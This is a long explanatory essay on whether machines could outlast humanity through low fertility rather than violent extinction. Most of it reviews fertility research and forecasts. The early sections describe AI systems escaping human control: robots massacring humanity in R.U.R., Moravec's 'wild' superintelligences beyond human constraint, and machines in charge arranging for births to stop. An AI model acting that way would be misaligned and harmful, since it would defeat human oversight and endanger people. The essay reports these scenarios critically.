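# Would Superintelligent Machines Outlast Humanity Through Falling Birth Rates Rather Than Violent Extinction?

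## What is being claimed, and who has claimed it?

Demographic extinction is the end of humanity because people have too few children for too long, without any mass killing. Some writers expect humanity to be replaced by its own machines in roughly this way. In their scenario, birth rates stay low, each generation is smaller than the last, and intelligent machines take over the work until eventually only the machines are left. The alternative is violent extinction, in which a catastrophe or an attack kills people faster than the population can recover. An engineered plague or a deliberate attack by machines could do that.

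The total fertility rate (TFR) is the number of children a woman would have over her life if birth rates at each age stayed at this year's levels. Replacement level is the TFR at which each generation is as large as the last. It is about 2.1 where few children die and nearer 2.2 for the world as a whole. It is above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and because some girls die before they can have children.

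A superintelligence is a machine, or system of machines, that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. It might still not be self-sufficient. If it needed human technicians to keep the power on, it would not outlast them for long.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that humanity will dwindle while machines carry on can mean different things, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support another.

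In the version with an independent decline, birth rates fall for reasons unrelated to machines, and the machines remain after people die out. Demographers study those reasons under the heading of the demographic transition, the historical change from high death and birth rates to low ones. This version depends almost entirely on population data. Its defenders have to show that low fertility will last for centuries everywhere, since one sizeable group that stayed above replacement would eventually repopulate the world.

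A stronger claim is that machines will cause people to have fewer children, perhaps by taking the jobs that pay for families or by providing artificial companions that compete with human partners. The computer scientist Subhash Kak forecasts a population collapse along these lines. Low birth rates alone can't support the claim, because fertility fell below replacement in many countries decades before machines were very capable. Evidence for it would have to show that births fell further where capable machines spread than they would have otherwise, and that the mechanism responsible is lasting.

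Another possibility is a chosen handover. People might agree to stop having children and leave the future to machines, or machines already in charge might arrange for births to stop. Assessing this possibility requires evidence about intentions and power. People who give up on having children remove only their own descendants, so a voluntary handover needs nearly unanimous consent. Without that consent it needs coercion, which makes demographic extinction harder to distinguish from violent extinction. If machines sterilised everyone without killing anyone, that would be a demographic extinction as defined above, but few people would call it peaceful.

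### Two conditions

Every version of the claim requires humans to die out and machines to keep going. It is easy to argue for one and assume the other. A falling TFR has no bearing on whether machines can mine ore, make chips and repair power stations unaided, and rapid progress in AI doesn't show whether the human population will reach zero or settle at some lower level.

If people die out but machines aren't self-sufficient, the machines eventually break down too. If machines become self-sufficient and people don't die out, the two share the world. The title question also depends on timing, since a slow decline in births can end humanity only if nothing violent does so first.

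### Čapek's robots

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", already has people dying out for lack of children. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers, each of which replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food. Domin, the factory's manager, expects that within ten years there will be no poverty and people will live only to perfect themselves.

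Ten years later, the population statistics in a newspaper show another week without births. Helena, now Domin's wife, asks Dr. Gall, one of the company's scientists, why. Gall first says that nobody knows, then that so many robots are coming out of the factory "that people are becoming superfluous". The universities have petitioned for limits on robot production, warning that mankind will otherwise die out from lack of fertility, but the shareholders refuse. Governments want more robot soldiers, and manufacturers keep ordering robots.

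Machines cause the decline in Čapek's play, and he is shrewd about why nobody stops it: everyone who could cut production stands to gain from the next batch. He explains the decline itself much less fully. Gall hints that Nature has taken offence, but no character weighs up having a child and decides against it, so Čapek anticipates the idea more than he explains how it would happen.

The robots kill nearly everyone before childlessness can end humanity. Even with no more births, the people already alive could have lived out their natural lives, but the robots, who outnumber them by at least a thousand to one, issue a manifesto ordering the killing of all mankind. By the epilogue, robot expeditions have searched the world and found no survivors. The only human left is Alquist, a builder they spared because he works with his hands.

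The robots' own future then looks nearly as bad. Helena has burnt the only copy of the formula for making them, and their machines now produce "only shapeless clods". Eight million robots have died in a year, and the rest expect to be gone within twenty years. Their one hope is a pair of robots who fall in love, whom Alquist sends off as a new Adam and Eve. Reading *R.U.R.* as a forecast of machine succession depends heavily on that last scene, and the play can be cited as a forecast of gentle decline only by ignoring the massacre.

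### Moravec's retirement plan

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, thought the machines had better prospects. *Mind Children* (1988) describes a future in which cultural change has brought humanity to an end and machines that humans built have taken its place. Moravec argues that humans pass on not only genes but also a growing stock of knowledge, stored in libraries and computers. So far, people have had to maintain and extend that knowledge. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will no longer need people and can pass from one generation of machines to the next without biology. Moravec calls this a genetic takeover, and it amounts to a precise statement of the second condition.

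Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) discusses what people would live on in the meantime. As robots take over farming and manufacturing, nearly everyone else earns a living by amusing other people. But service workers get paid largely because people in the primary industries buy their services, and robots don't buy any. Money accumulates with the owners of the robot companies. In the extreme case, warehouses fill with essential goods that nobody can afford.

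Moravec's remedy is to tax the robot companies and pay the money out through the pension system, lowering the retirement age in stages until it reaches birth. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, the plan is to "retire the entire human race". Kuwait and Switzerland serve as models of how a population might live on other people's labour without its society breaking down. Humans would stay in control because only they could vote and because the law would be part of the companies' software. Anyone could become a machine, but would have to give up legal standing as a human being and leave Earth.

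Moravec doesn't expect the retirement to last forever. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of his later book *Robot* (1999), he warns that robots could rather quickly "displace us from existence" and advises humanity "to bow out when we can no longer contribute". He writes that "tame" superintelligences might support people for a while, but that the future belongs to the "wild" ones, which are beyond human constraint. *Robots* (1999), an article about the book in The Futurist, highlighted his suggestion that people might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets.

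Moravec writes about retirement and fading away, but none of these texts contains a reason for births to fall, so reading him as predicting demographic extinction requires adding something he left out. A guaranteed income from birth doesn't stop anyone from having a family, and *The Age of Robots* counts time with children among the attractions of a life without work.

The later stages of his story are harsher than "retirement" suggests. In Moravec's *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), robot companies set up research divisions in space. Some of the parent firms fail, and their divisions go on redesigning themselves with nobody in charge. An entity that can't keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and Moravec thinks this may be a routine fate for humans who stay too long on Earth before converting themselves into machines. *Superhumanism* (1995), Charles Platt's profile of Moravec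 for Wired, reports that when Platt suggested the rules for robot companies looked fundamentally unstable, Moravec agreed.

Platt describes the outcome as extinction "in our present form", which fits humans being absorbed or converted but describes a dwindling population poorly. Moravec rejected the word "demise". In a passage in Elon University's database of predictions, he calls the robots "a continuation of us", comparing them to children who succeed their parents. Whether that makes the outcome better is a moral question that doesn't affect the forecast.

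### The idea among AI developers in 2026

Moravec's phrase "mind children" has come back into use, now in connection with reproduction. Laura Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, an article for The Guardian, describes a dinner party in Silicon Valley where all the guests worked in AI. The host congratulated them on being the last generation that would need to think about "procreating biologically", since people could upload their consciousnesses instead. In this version, humans choose the handover and have no children because uploading replaces reproduction. The story is weak evidence because Spinney heard it from an unnamed researcher who was paraphrasing the host. It shows that some people in the industry talk like this, but not how many.

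Three days before Spinney's article appeared, Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reported on an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI fit to take humanity's place. One attendee, former US Congress member Brad Carson, disagreed with that goal and argued for AI as a tool for human flourishing.

Critics call the general outlook successionism. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that it appeals to people because thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and an ideology that presents replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves that pain. If so, successionist ideas would probably spread whether or not they were good predictions, so their popularity is little evidence of what will happen. Their popularity could still matter if the people building the machines hold these ideas, but even those people would have no obvious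 way of getting several billion others to stop having children.

### Forecasts that stop short of extinction

Unlike Moravec, Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired, starts with birth rates. In *The Handoff to Bots* (2025), published on The Technium, he expects the global population to start declining in about two decades, while official projections put the start about four decades away. He sees nothing that would halt the decline on its own, and expects the population to keep falling towards zero "unless something reverses it".

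Kelly worries mainly about the economy, which has always relied on growing numbers of workers and customers. He proposes building machines that consume as well as produce. Robots would make most goods for other robots, and AI agents would do most of their thinking for other agents. A person's agents might watch a million times more video than the person does, so that the little the person sees is far better. People would keep the activities in which efficiency doesn't matter, such as art, exploration, and sitting with friends who are ill.

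In Kelly's account, machines fill the places of "never-to-be-born humans" rather than displacing living people, who remain the main beneficiaries. The birth rate falls independently, and automation is a response to the decline. Kelly thinks it is no coincidence that people are inventing artificial minds just as they stop having enough children, but he doesn't describe any way that the machines reduce births.

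In Kelly's optimistic account, the machine economy exists to serve the relatively few people who remain, but their number keeps shrinking until something intervenes. The economy could serve a shrinking population for a long time, but if nothing intervened, it would eventually have nobody left to serve. Kelly doesn't discuss what the machines would do then. He accepts the premise of demographic extinction without drawing the conclusion, presumably because he expects a remedy.

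In MIT Technology Review's *Human legacies when robots rule the earth*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that jobs vary enormously in the computing power they require. Machines might therefore displace workers at a mild and fairly constant rate, even while computers improve exponentially. It could take many centuries, but robots would plausibly end up doing nearly all jobs, and they could do them in cities, professions and firms much like today's.

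A world that robots dominate in this sense could still have people in it. Hanson notes that complex life did not eliminate bacteria. The comparison reasonably answers the fear that a more capable newcomer always wipes out what was there before. It is less useful for the scenario in which humans stop multiplying, because bacteria survived by continuing to multiply.

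## Why are birth rates below replacement, and will they stay there?

Much of the fall in birth rates that demographic extinction would require has already happened. More than two-thirds of people live in countries with below-replacement fertility, according to the Economics Observatory. It is harder to say whether low fertility will last. The theory demographers have long used to explain the fall gives no reason for it to stop at any particular number, and few of the countries where fertility fell early have seen it recover.

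### The demographic transition

Textbooks usually draw the demographic transition as two lines, one for the birth rate and one for the death rate. The lines start close together at a high level and end close together at a low one. The American demographer Frank Notestein gave the theory its classic form in 1945.

Before the demographic transition, birth and death rates were both high and nearly equal. The economist Weil (2024), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, estimates that world population grew from about 231 million at the time of Christ to 438 million in 1500, or about one percent per generation. Women who reached adulthood often had five or more children, but so many people died young that each generation only just replaced the last.

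In 1798, the English economist Thomas Malthus explained why births and deaths stayed so close. The amount of land was fixed, so a larger population left less food for each person. Hunger killed some people and led others to marry later, which slowed growth. When the population was small, people ate better and more of their children survived. Any departure from replacement therefore tended to correct itself.

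Death rates began to fall in Europe in the late eighteenth or early nineteenth century, as people grew richer, cities got clean water and, later, medicine improved. Birth rates stayed high for a while, so populations grew quickly. Countries where the decline began later got several of these improvements within a short time. Antibiotics, for instance, saved lives in places where most people were still malnourished. Death rates in these countries fell faster than they had in Europe, and populations grew faster too.

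Then birth rates fell. The usual explanation is that parents care about how many of their children survive. If they want S surviving children and each child has a probability p of reaching adulthood, they need about S/p births. When 40 percent of children survive, a couple needs five births to expect two survivors, but when 99 percent survive, two births are nearly always enough. Parents take time to notice that fewer children are dying, and customs about marriage and family take longer to change, so birth rates fall later than death rates.

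Good evidence supports this part of the theory. *A Cohort Perspective on Latin America's Fertility Transition* (Calles and Vogl, 2026) used census records from 17 countries to follow women born between the 1920s and the 1970s. Within each region, the number of children per woman fell one-for-one with mortality.

The number of surviving children that parents wanted was also falling, for reasons that had little to do with child deaths. If it had always been two, birth and death rates would have met again and the population would have stopped growing, as in the textbook diagram. Weil lists several reasons why it fell. Education became more valuable, so parents spent more on each child. Families moved to cities, where children were less useful as workers. Governments began to provide the old-age support that people had once needed from their children. Religion weakened, women gained other opportunities,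 and contraception became cheap and reliable.

It would be a remarkable coincidence if all these changes together brought fertility to exactly 2.1. Weil calls the meeting of the two lines at the end of the diagram "entirely a fiction". Malthus's mechanism once kept births and deaths in balance, but it no longer works in rich countries, where incomes depend little on land and people have far fewer children than the much poorer people Malthus observed.

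Averages of about two children don't come from nearly everyone having two, even though many parents would say that two feels right. Among American women born in 1960, who averaged 2.0 children, only 35 percent had exactly two.

Notestein himself didn't expect fertility to settle at replacement. In 1945 he described the populations of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand as in "incipient decline", and thought reversing it would probably take "drastic governmental policies of an essentially totalitarian kind". The baby boom and later immigration postponed the decline, and the idea that fertility would naturally settle at replacement caught on despite his view. Until around 2000, the UN's central projections generally assumed that countries would end up at replacement level.

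Fertility could still rise, because the theory has no anchor at 2.1 or at any lower level. Demographic extinction requires every population to shrink, but Weil thinks that different countries, regions and ethnic groups may settle at different fertility levels, with some shrinking almost indefinitely and others growing.

### Explanations for the further fall

Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, explained small families by treating the number of children and the money spent on each as a joint decision. Suppose a family has n children, spends q on each and spends c on everything else. Its budget is then:

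c + nq = income

The cost of an additional child depends on how much parents spend on each child, and the cost of raising that spending depends on how many children they have. If parents decide that each child needs $100,000 of schooling and care instead of $50,000, a third child costs twice as much as before. If they then have two children instead of three, any further improvement in schooling costs them a third less. A modest rise in the value of education can therefore produce a large fall in family size.

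In 2000 Oded Galor and David Weil built this trade-off into a theory of long-run economic growth, in which technological progress makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them better. Those children grow up to produce more technological progress, which raises the value of education again. This explains how rising incomes, which led to more births in Malthus's time, could later lead to fewer. The theory doesn't predict that the decline will stop at two children per couple.

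The trade-off also explains why parents have two children instead of four better than it explains why people have none, since people without children have nobody to spend the extra money on. It therefore matters how much of the fall comes from childlessness. Geruso and Spears (2025) studied this in *Childless or Child-fewer?* using cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in the same year have had by the end of their childbearing years. Cohort fertility equals the share of women who become mothers multiplied by the average number of children per mother, so it can fall because either number falls.

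In the mostly European countries they studied, childlessness accounted for 37 percent of the fall in fertility between women born around 1956 and those born around 1976. In India, it accounted for less than a tenth of the difference between high- and low-fertility districts. The rest came from mothers having smaller families, as Becker's account would lead one to expect.

However, countries differ greatly in how much childlessness contributes to falling fertility. Japanese women born in 1959 averaged 1.87 children, and 15 percent had none. Those born in 1979 averaged 1.48, and 27 percent had none. Childlessness explains nearly two-thirds of that fall. In Portugal, where cohort fertility fell by almost the same amount over the same period, it explains less than a third. A single explanation would have to account for both the rise in childlessness in Japan and mothers stopping at one child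 in Portugal.

Changed values might explain both. In the 1980s the demographers Ron Lesthaeghe and Dirk van de Kaa proposed that rich countries were going through a "second demographic transition". According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *On Fertility*, the theory is that people put more weight on self-fulfilment, autonomy and a modern lifestyle, and that they marry later or not at all, postpone children, and find it more acceptable to have few or none.

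Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, combine this idea with Becker's. They add social norms to his model, along with the widening range of other ways adults can spend their time and money. They think "shifting priorities" have made parenthood less central to adult life, and that this explains the decline better than any particular cost or policy does.

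Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, puts more weight on disagreement between men and women. Women often gain from abandoning traditional roles, while men generally gain from keeping them. If a woman with a career doubts that a husband will do his share at home, she may decide against children or wait until it is too late. So people might not have families even if they want them as much as ever.

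Explanations based on values are hard to test. If the main evidence that people care less about parenthood is that they have fewer children, the explanation nearly restates what it is supposed to explain. Values can also change back. They changed a great deal within two generations, so they are a weak basis for predicting what people will want in two hundred years.

In 2006, Wolfgang Lutz, Vegard Skirbekk and Maria Rita Testa proposed the low-fertility trap, a theory that fertility might not recover because low birth rates sustain themselves. Fewer births now mean fewer potential mothers in thirty years. Children who grow up among small families may come to see them as ideal. An ageing population also puts pressure on taxes and pensions, so young adults may put off having children because they can't afford the standard of living they grew up expecting.

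The change in ideals is more relevant to extinction than the shortage of potential mothers, because it could keep fertility low, in principle for generations. The shortage makes a population smaller by reducing the total number of births, but it doesn't reduce the number of births per woman.

Some countries have escaped very low fertility, which counts against a strict version of the trap. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares forecasts that start in 2006 with what happened afterwards. Fertility in Germany, Slovenia and Romania recovered from very low levels, while in South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong it fell further, although the models had predicted a recovery. The European recoveries still ended below replacement, so if there is a trap, fertility seems able to rise and fall within it without returning to two children per woman.

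### Current fertility and the main forecasts

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world's total fertility rate at 2.3, or about 2.25 before rounding, down from 3.3 in 1990. In the UN's central projection, the population grows from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN gives an 80 percent chance that the population will peak this century.

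Most of the growth still to come is population momentum, the growth that continues after fertility falls because many people are still young. The UN attributes 79 percent of the increase expected by 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to today's youthful age structure. Momentum can hide low fertility for decades. Japan's total fertility rate fell below replacement in 1974, but deaths didn't exceed births until 2005.

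The UN normally revises its population projections every two years (Wilmoth, 2024, *Overview of the World Population Prospects 2024*). By late October 2026 it had not published a 2026 revision, and the UN Population Division still presented the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

Fertility varies widely around the world average. PRB, a population research organisation in Washington, puts Africa's fertility at 4.1 children per woman, with Chad at 6.0 and Mauritius at 1.2. South Korea, at around 0.8, and Singapore, at 0.87 in 2025, are at the bottom.

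The Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates births and deaths as part of its work on health, published lower forecasts than the UN's in The Lancet in March 2024. It expects the world's TFR to fall to 1.83 in 2050 and 1.59 in 2100, when 198 of 204 countries and territories would be below replacement. The UN expects about 1.8 in 2100.

The two organisations' agreement about the present is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. Pritchett (2025) points out that the UN, the Global Burden of Disease project and a third forecasting group in Austria all rely on roughly the same original sources for each country. If a country's surveys overstate its births, all three are likely to make the same error.

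In the working paper *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) think that fertility is already lower than the UN's figures imply. They conclude that humanity is probably below replacement as of 2026, for the first time in history. Their estimate of current fertility is only slightly lower than the UN's. They put the global replacement level at about 2.20 and current fertility at roughly the same figure, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

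Global fertility is so close to replacement that nobody can be confident about the year it falls below. Fernández-Villaverde put it in 2023, according to Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren't Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024), while the UN's central projection puts it about two decades from now.

The disagreement about the future is much larger. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, roughly thirty years earlier and 1.3 billion lower than the UN projects. They base this partly on recent births in 37 countries, which were about 1.65 million, or 9.3 percent, below the UN's projections.

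Those figures imply that the UN had projected nearly 18 million births in the 37 countries. If they cover a single year, that is only around an eighth of the world's births. Countries that publish birth counts promptly are also seldom the poorest, where most of the uncertainty lies. The shortfall is good evidence that the UN's projections were too high for the 37 countries, but weaker evidence about its projections for Nigeria or Chad.

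Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also fitted a single-factor model to the fertility of 236 countries since 1950. A model of this kind separates movements that countries share from those that are particular to each. In its usual form, the fertility of country i in year t is:

fertility(i, t) = a(i) + b(i) × F(t) + u(i, t)

Here a(i) is country i's baseline. F(t) is the common factor, which is the same for every country in a given year, and b(i) is how strongly country i responds to it. The remainder, u(i, t), is whatever the common factor can't account for. If it keeps falling year after year, the country has a downward trend of its own.

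They found that the common component peaked in 1978, and that country-specific trends now account for the decline. Of those trends, 219 are negative, and none is levelling off. The steepest falls have come in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, groups that many forecasters had expected to keep the world average up.

The causes could still be global. A single factor captures what happens in many countries at the same time, so if a cause spread around the world and reached Brazil twenty years before Kenya, much of its effect could appear as separate national trends. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick go on to propose a cause that applies everywhere.

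One proposed explanation for low birth rates is modernity itself. Life in a modern society depends on large organisations and formal credentials, which makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Women's position outside the home has also changed more than men's position inside it. Fertility fell even in countries that were still poor as this way of life spread to them.

They add that children come in whole numbers, so small changes in family life can move the average a lot. Fertility would fall from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman if half of women had one fewer child.

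Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick rightly present this as a conjecture. They find that none of the usual candidates, such as income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanisation, fits the pattern, and they think smartphones speed up the decline more than they cause it. That leaves them with changing norms, "more by elimination than by conviction". Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, a blog post about the paper, suggests that the 1978 peak points to birth control, which became available in practice more slowly and unevenly than simple accounts imply.

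Modernity is also such a broad explanation that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Israel might be a counterexample, because it is rich, urban and highly educated, yet its fertility has stayed near three births per woman.

If the conjecture is right, fertility should stay low for as long as people live in modern societies. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small recovery as women stop postponing births, but not much more "short of a large change in society". Their guesses are about 1 for East Asia, 1.2 for Latin America and perhaps 1.5 for northern Europe. They think probably only very religious societies will sustain even 1.8. They also say AI, or a change in who makes up the population, could alter all of this.

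Major forecasts like these rarely go past 2100, as *Long-term population projections* (2024) notes, though an extinction through low birth rates would happen well after that date.

### How far past forecasts missed

Forecasters have made large mistakes in both directions. In the 1930s and 1940s, many expected Western populations to shrink, but then came the baby boom. In the 1960s and 1970s, prominent writers expected overpopulation to cause mass starvation, just as fertility was beginning to fall across much of the world. Prospect's *Too few people?* points out that demographers predicted neither the baby boom nor the later fall below replacement in rich countries.

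More recently, the UN's projections have mostly been too high. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) sets out the revisions. In 2019 the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the number still growing. In 2022 it expected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and in 2024 a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084. The United Nations (2024) says its latest figure for 2100 is 700 million (6 percent) lower than it anticipated a decade earlier. Over the same decade, its estimate of the chance that the population will peak this century rose from about 30 percent to 80 percent.

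Errors for single countries can be much larger than the 6 percent revision. The UN overestimated South Korea's 2023 births by about half. It projected about 350,000, and the country recorded 230,000, according to figures Fernández-Villaverde cites in his interview with Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*.

Much of this error comes from expecting fertility to recover. The UN's method allows for fertility to rise again after falling very low. Fernández-Villaverde, quoted in AEI's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think*, says the assumed rebound "does not make a lot of sense", citing South Korea as an example.

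*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* compares forecasts from 2006, and its results partly support him. One of the models it tests is BayesTFR, a statistical program that implements the UN's approach. For Portugal and Poland, BayesTFR projected a larger and longer recovery in fertility than the slight one that followed. It also projected a recovery for Taiwan and Hong Kong, but fertility there ended lower than it began.

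But BayesTFR was more accurate than the other models for Germany and Slovenia, where fertility recovered. All five models forecast declines in Vietnam and Israel, where fertility held steady. BayesTFR and two others also forecast declines in Uzbekistan and Mongolia, where fertility rose. The researchers picked these countries after looking at the results, so the examples show that each kind of error happens but not how often.

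Recent experience is a good reason to expect the next UN revision to be lower again, but not to extend the downward trend for centuries. The forecasters who expected decline in the 1940s also relied on a long run of falling birth rates, and they were wrong within a few years.

### Has low fertility ever recovered?

The TFR can rise or fall without any change in how many children women eventually have. If a woman has her second child at 34 instead of 27, she still has two children, but the second birth counts towards a later year. When many women postpone births at once, the TFR is lower for as long as the postponement continues. As a rough rule, if the average age at childbirth rises by a tenth of a year every year, the TFR is about 10 percent too low. Women who will average 1.8 children would then have a TFR of about 1.6.

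For this reason Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, look for recoveries in cohort fertility, which postponement can't distort. They report that in the Human Fertility Database, a collection of high-quality birth records, cohort fertility has fallen below 1.9 in 24 countries and hasn't returned to 2.1 in any of them (quoted in *Can fertility return to replacement levels?*, 2026, a blog post about the article).

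This is the best evidence that low fertility lasts, but it depends partly on the choice of cutoff. The United States isn't among the 24 because its cohort fertility didn't fall below 1.9. American women born in 1958 averaged 1.99 children, which was below replacement, and those born in 1978 averaged 2.20. So a country can recover from at least a shallow dip below replacement. American annual rates have fallen considerably since 2009, and the women now in their twenties and thirties may well end up with smaller families.

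Mongolia had a more striking recovery in its annual figures. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *A New Normal*, Mongolian women averaged 7.3 children in 1974 and fewer than two by 2005, after which the birth rate rose steeply. Some of that rise could be due to a change in when women had children, but we can't tell how much from the TFR alone.

The record is also short. Researchers can't count a cohort's children fully until its women are in their forties, so the most recent usable cohorts were born in the late 1970s. Polish women born in 1958 still averaged 2.20 children, so for countries like Poland, "never recovered" means that cohort fertility stayed low among women born over about twenty years. The 24 countries aren't independent tests either, since most are European and went through similar changes at about the same time.

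Geruso and Spears conclude that persistent low fertility is "a likely future", though they say future birth rates remain uncertain. That seems right for this century, since nobody has identified a force that would bring fertility back to replacement, and almost no country has returned to that level by accident. But a few decades of data from two dozen countries can't support a confident forecast either way over the many centuries that extinction would take.

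### Attempts to raise the birth rate

Governments have tried to raise birth rates. Weil reports that the number of countries with policies to do so grew from 19 in 1986 to 55 in 2015. Japan began its efforts after the "1.57 shock" of 1989, when its TFR fell to 1.57 and alarmed the government. After repeated rounds of new laws and programmes, its TFR was 1.36 in 2019. Aris reports that Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year, after its TFR fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade.

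These cases don't prove that the policies did nothing, since fertility might have fallen further without them. Geruso and Spears argue that policies can change annual fertility figures considerably while barely changing how many children women have over their lives. For example, a bonus for new parents may persuade a couple to have their second child this year instead of in three years. Births rise and the policy appears to work, but a few years later births drop because those couples already have the children they wanted.

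Romania went much further than bonuses. In the 1960s Nicolae Ceaușescu's government banned abortion and made modern contraception practically unobtainable. This was close to the totalitarian policy that Notestein had imagined. The TFR rose sharply but briefly, and Geruso and Spears find no effect on completed cohort fertility.

Governments have had more success lowering birth rates than raising them. In the 1970s, China's "Later, Longer, Fewer" campaign pressed people to marry later, space out their births and have fewer children. China's TFR fell from about 6 to 2.75 during the decade, before the one-child policy began. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* describes research by Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues, who estimate that the campaign lowered fertility by almost one birth per woman. Most of that decline came from people having fewer children rather than having them later.

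Fertility in China was already falling, so the campaign reinforced an existing trend. Even so, a determined state has cut lifetime births on a huge scale, while no state has restored them to replacement and kept them there. This difference matters for the version of the scenario in which somebody chooses to end human reproduction.

All this evidence comes from policies that governments have tried. Most of them made up for only a small part of the money, time and earnings that parents give up to raise a child. A society that treated low fertility as a threat to its survival might spend many times more. Nobody knows how that would affect birth rates, and a population shrinking towards zero would have a long time to try different policies.

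### Does fertility rise again in highly developed countries?

Evidence once seemed to show that fertility would recover without much help. In a 2009 Nature study, Mikko Myrskylä, Hans-Peter Kohler and Francesco Billari compared fertility with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. In 1975, more developed countries had lower fertility all the way up the scale. By 2005, the most developed countries tended to have higher fertility than those slightly below them. The researchers found a similar reversal when they followed countries over time.

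If development first lowered fertility and then raised it, low birth rates would be a stage that countries passed through as they grew richer, and demographic extinction would be very unlikely. But most of the countries on the rising part of the curve were still below replacement, so the study showed only a partial recovery and gave no reason to think fertility would keep rising to 2.1.

Cohort data briefly seemed to point the same way. In *New Cohort Fertility Forecasts for the Developed World*, Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng (2012) forecast completed family sizes for women who were still having children, and expected the long decline to flatten out or reverse in many countries.

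Weil repeated the 2009 comparison with data from 2019 and found that the rebound had disappeared. Fertility seems to stop falling once countries are highly developed, but it doesn't rise. US fertility, which had been close to replacement, fell substantially after 2009. Singapore and South Korea, among the world's most developed countries, have some of the lowest fertility ever recorded.

The timing of births probably explains part of what happened. By the early 2000s, women in several rich countries had been postponing births for decades. When postponement slowed, the TFR rose even where family sizes had barely changed. A comparison using 2005 data would have included some countries during that rise. Birth rates in many of them fell again after the 2008 financial crisis.

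The relationship between development and fertility could still turn positive in a less encouraging way, if fertility in poorer countries falls below that in rich ones. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think the richest nations may end up with the highest fertility in the world, even with all of them below replacement. Thompson notes that Tokyo already has higher fertility than Mexico City, Bogotá or Santiago.

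## How long would low birth rates take to end humanity?

If fertility stayed below replacement everywhere, humanity would eventually die out. At fertility rates common today, a rough calculation usually puts extinction more than a thousand years away. Published extinction dates range from 2394 to 3607, mostly because forecasters disagree about how far fertility will fall and whether it will ever stop falling.

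### The arithmetic of decline

The calculation uses the net reproduction rate, R, which is the size of each generation relative to the one before it. If R is 0.7, a generation of 1,000 people has 700 children, 490 grandchildren and 343 great-grandchildren. A population that starts with N people therefore has this many after g generations:

N × R^g

To find when it falls to some threshold M, set the expression equal to M and take logarithms:

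g = ln(N/M) / −ln(R)

Multiplying g by the length of a generation gives the answer in years. The table shows the results for 10 billion people and 25-year generations, rounded to the nearest five years. The second column is the TFR, which equals R times the replacement level of 2.1.

| R | Approximate TFR | Time to halve | Time to reach 10,000 people | Time to reach one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
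| 0.5 | 1.05 | 25 years | 500 years | 830 years |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 50 years | 970 years | 1,615 years |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 165 years | 3,280 years | 5,465 years |

The starting population has little effect on the time to extinction. With 20 billion people instead of 10 billion, the R = 0.7 case lasts only about 50 years longer. Small differences in fertility can change the time greatly, especially near replacement, where R is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to zero.

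Robin Hanson has estimated that humanity would die out in 830 years if fertility averaged 1.0 children per woman, and in 1,660 years if it averaged 1.4. He takes replacement to be two children per woman. His second estimate is slightly longer than the 1,615 years in the table because he has the population halving every two generations, when it would fall to 0.49 of its size (0.7 × 0.7). With replacement at 2.1, a TFR of 1.4 gives an R of 0.67 and extinction in about 1,420 years. On Minds Almost Meeting, a podcast he hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson said that something else would happen before the 1,600 years were up, though perhaps not for several centuries.

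A generation of 25 years is also rather short. *The time to decline* (Schoen, 2018) gives the average age at which women have children as 28.6 in the United States and 31.4 in Italy. Thirty-year generations would make every time in the table a fifth longer.

The formula also leaves out population momentum, which delays the start of the decline. Schoen measured a similar delay by following a group of girls born in the same years and their daughters, granddaughters and so on. He asked when the number of them still alive, across all generations, would fall below the size of the original group.

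If R is 0.75 and everyone lives to 85, it takes about 150 years. The family grows to two and a half times its original size over the first 80 years, because daughters and granddaughters are born while the founders are still alive. The total drops sharply when the founders die, fluctuates further, and then declines steadily by about 5 percent every five years. With Italy's birth and death rates it takes about 127 years, and with American rates from 2012, when R was 0.92, it takes over 340.

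This delay happens only once, and it doesn't slow the decline that follows.

### What the long projections assume

Demographers who project populations over centuries use more detailed models that follow each age group separately, but their results still depend mainly on the fertility rate they choose. The UN's 2004 report *World Population to 2300* projects about 9 billion people in 2300 if fertility settles at around two children per woman, 2.3 billion if it settles a quarter of a child lower, and 36.4 billion if it settles a quarter of a child higher.

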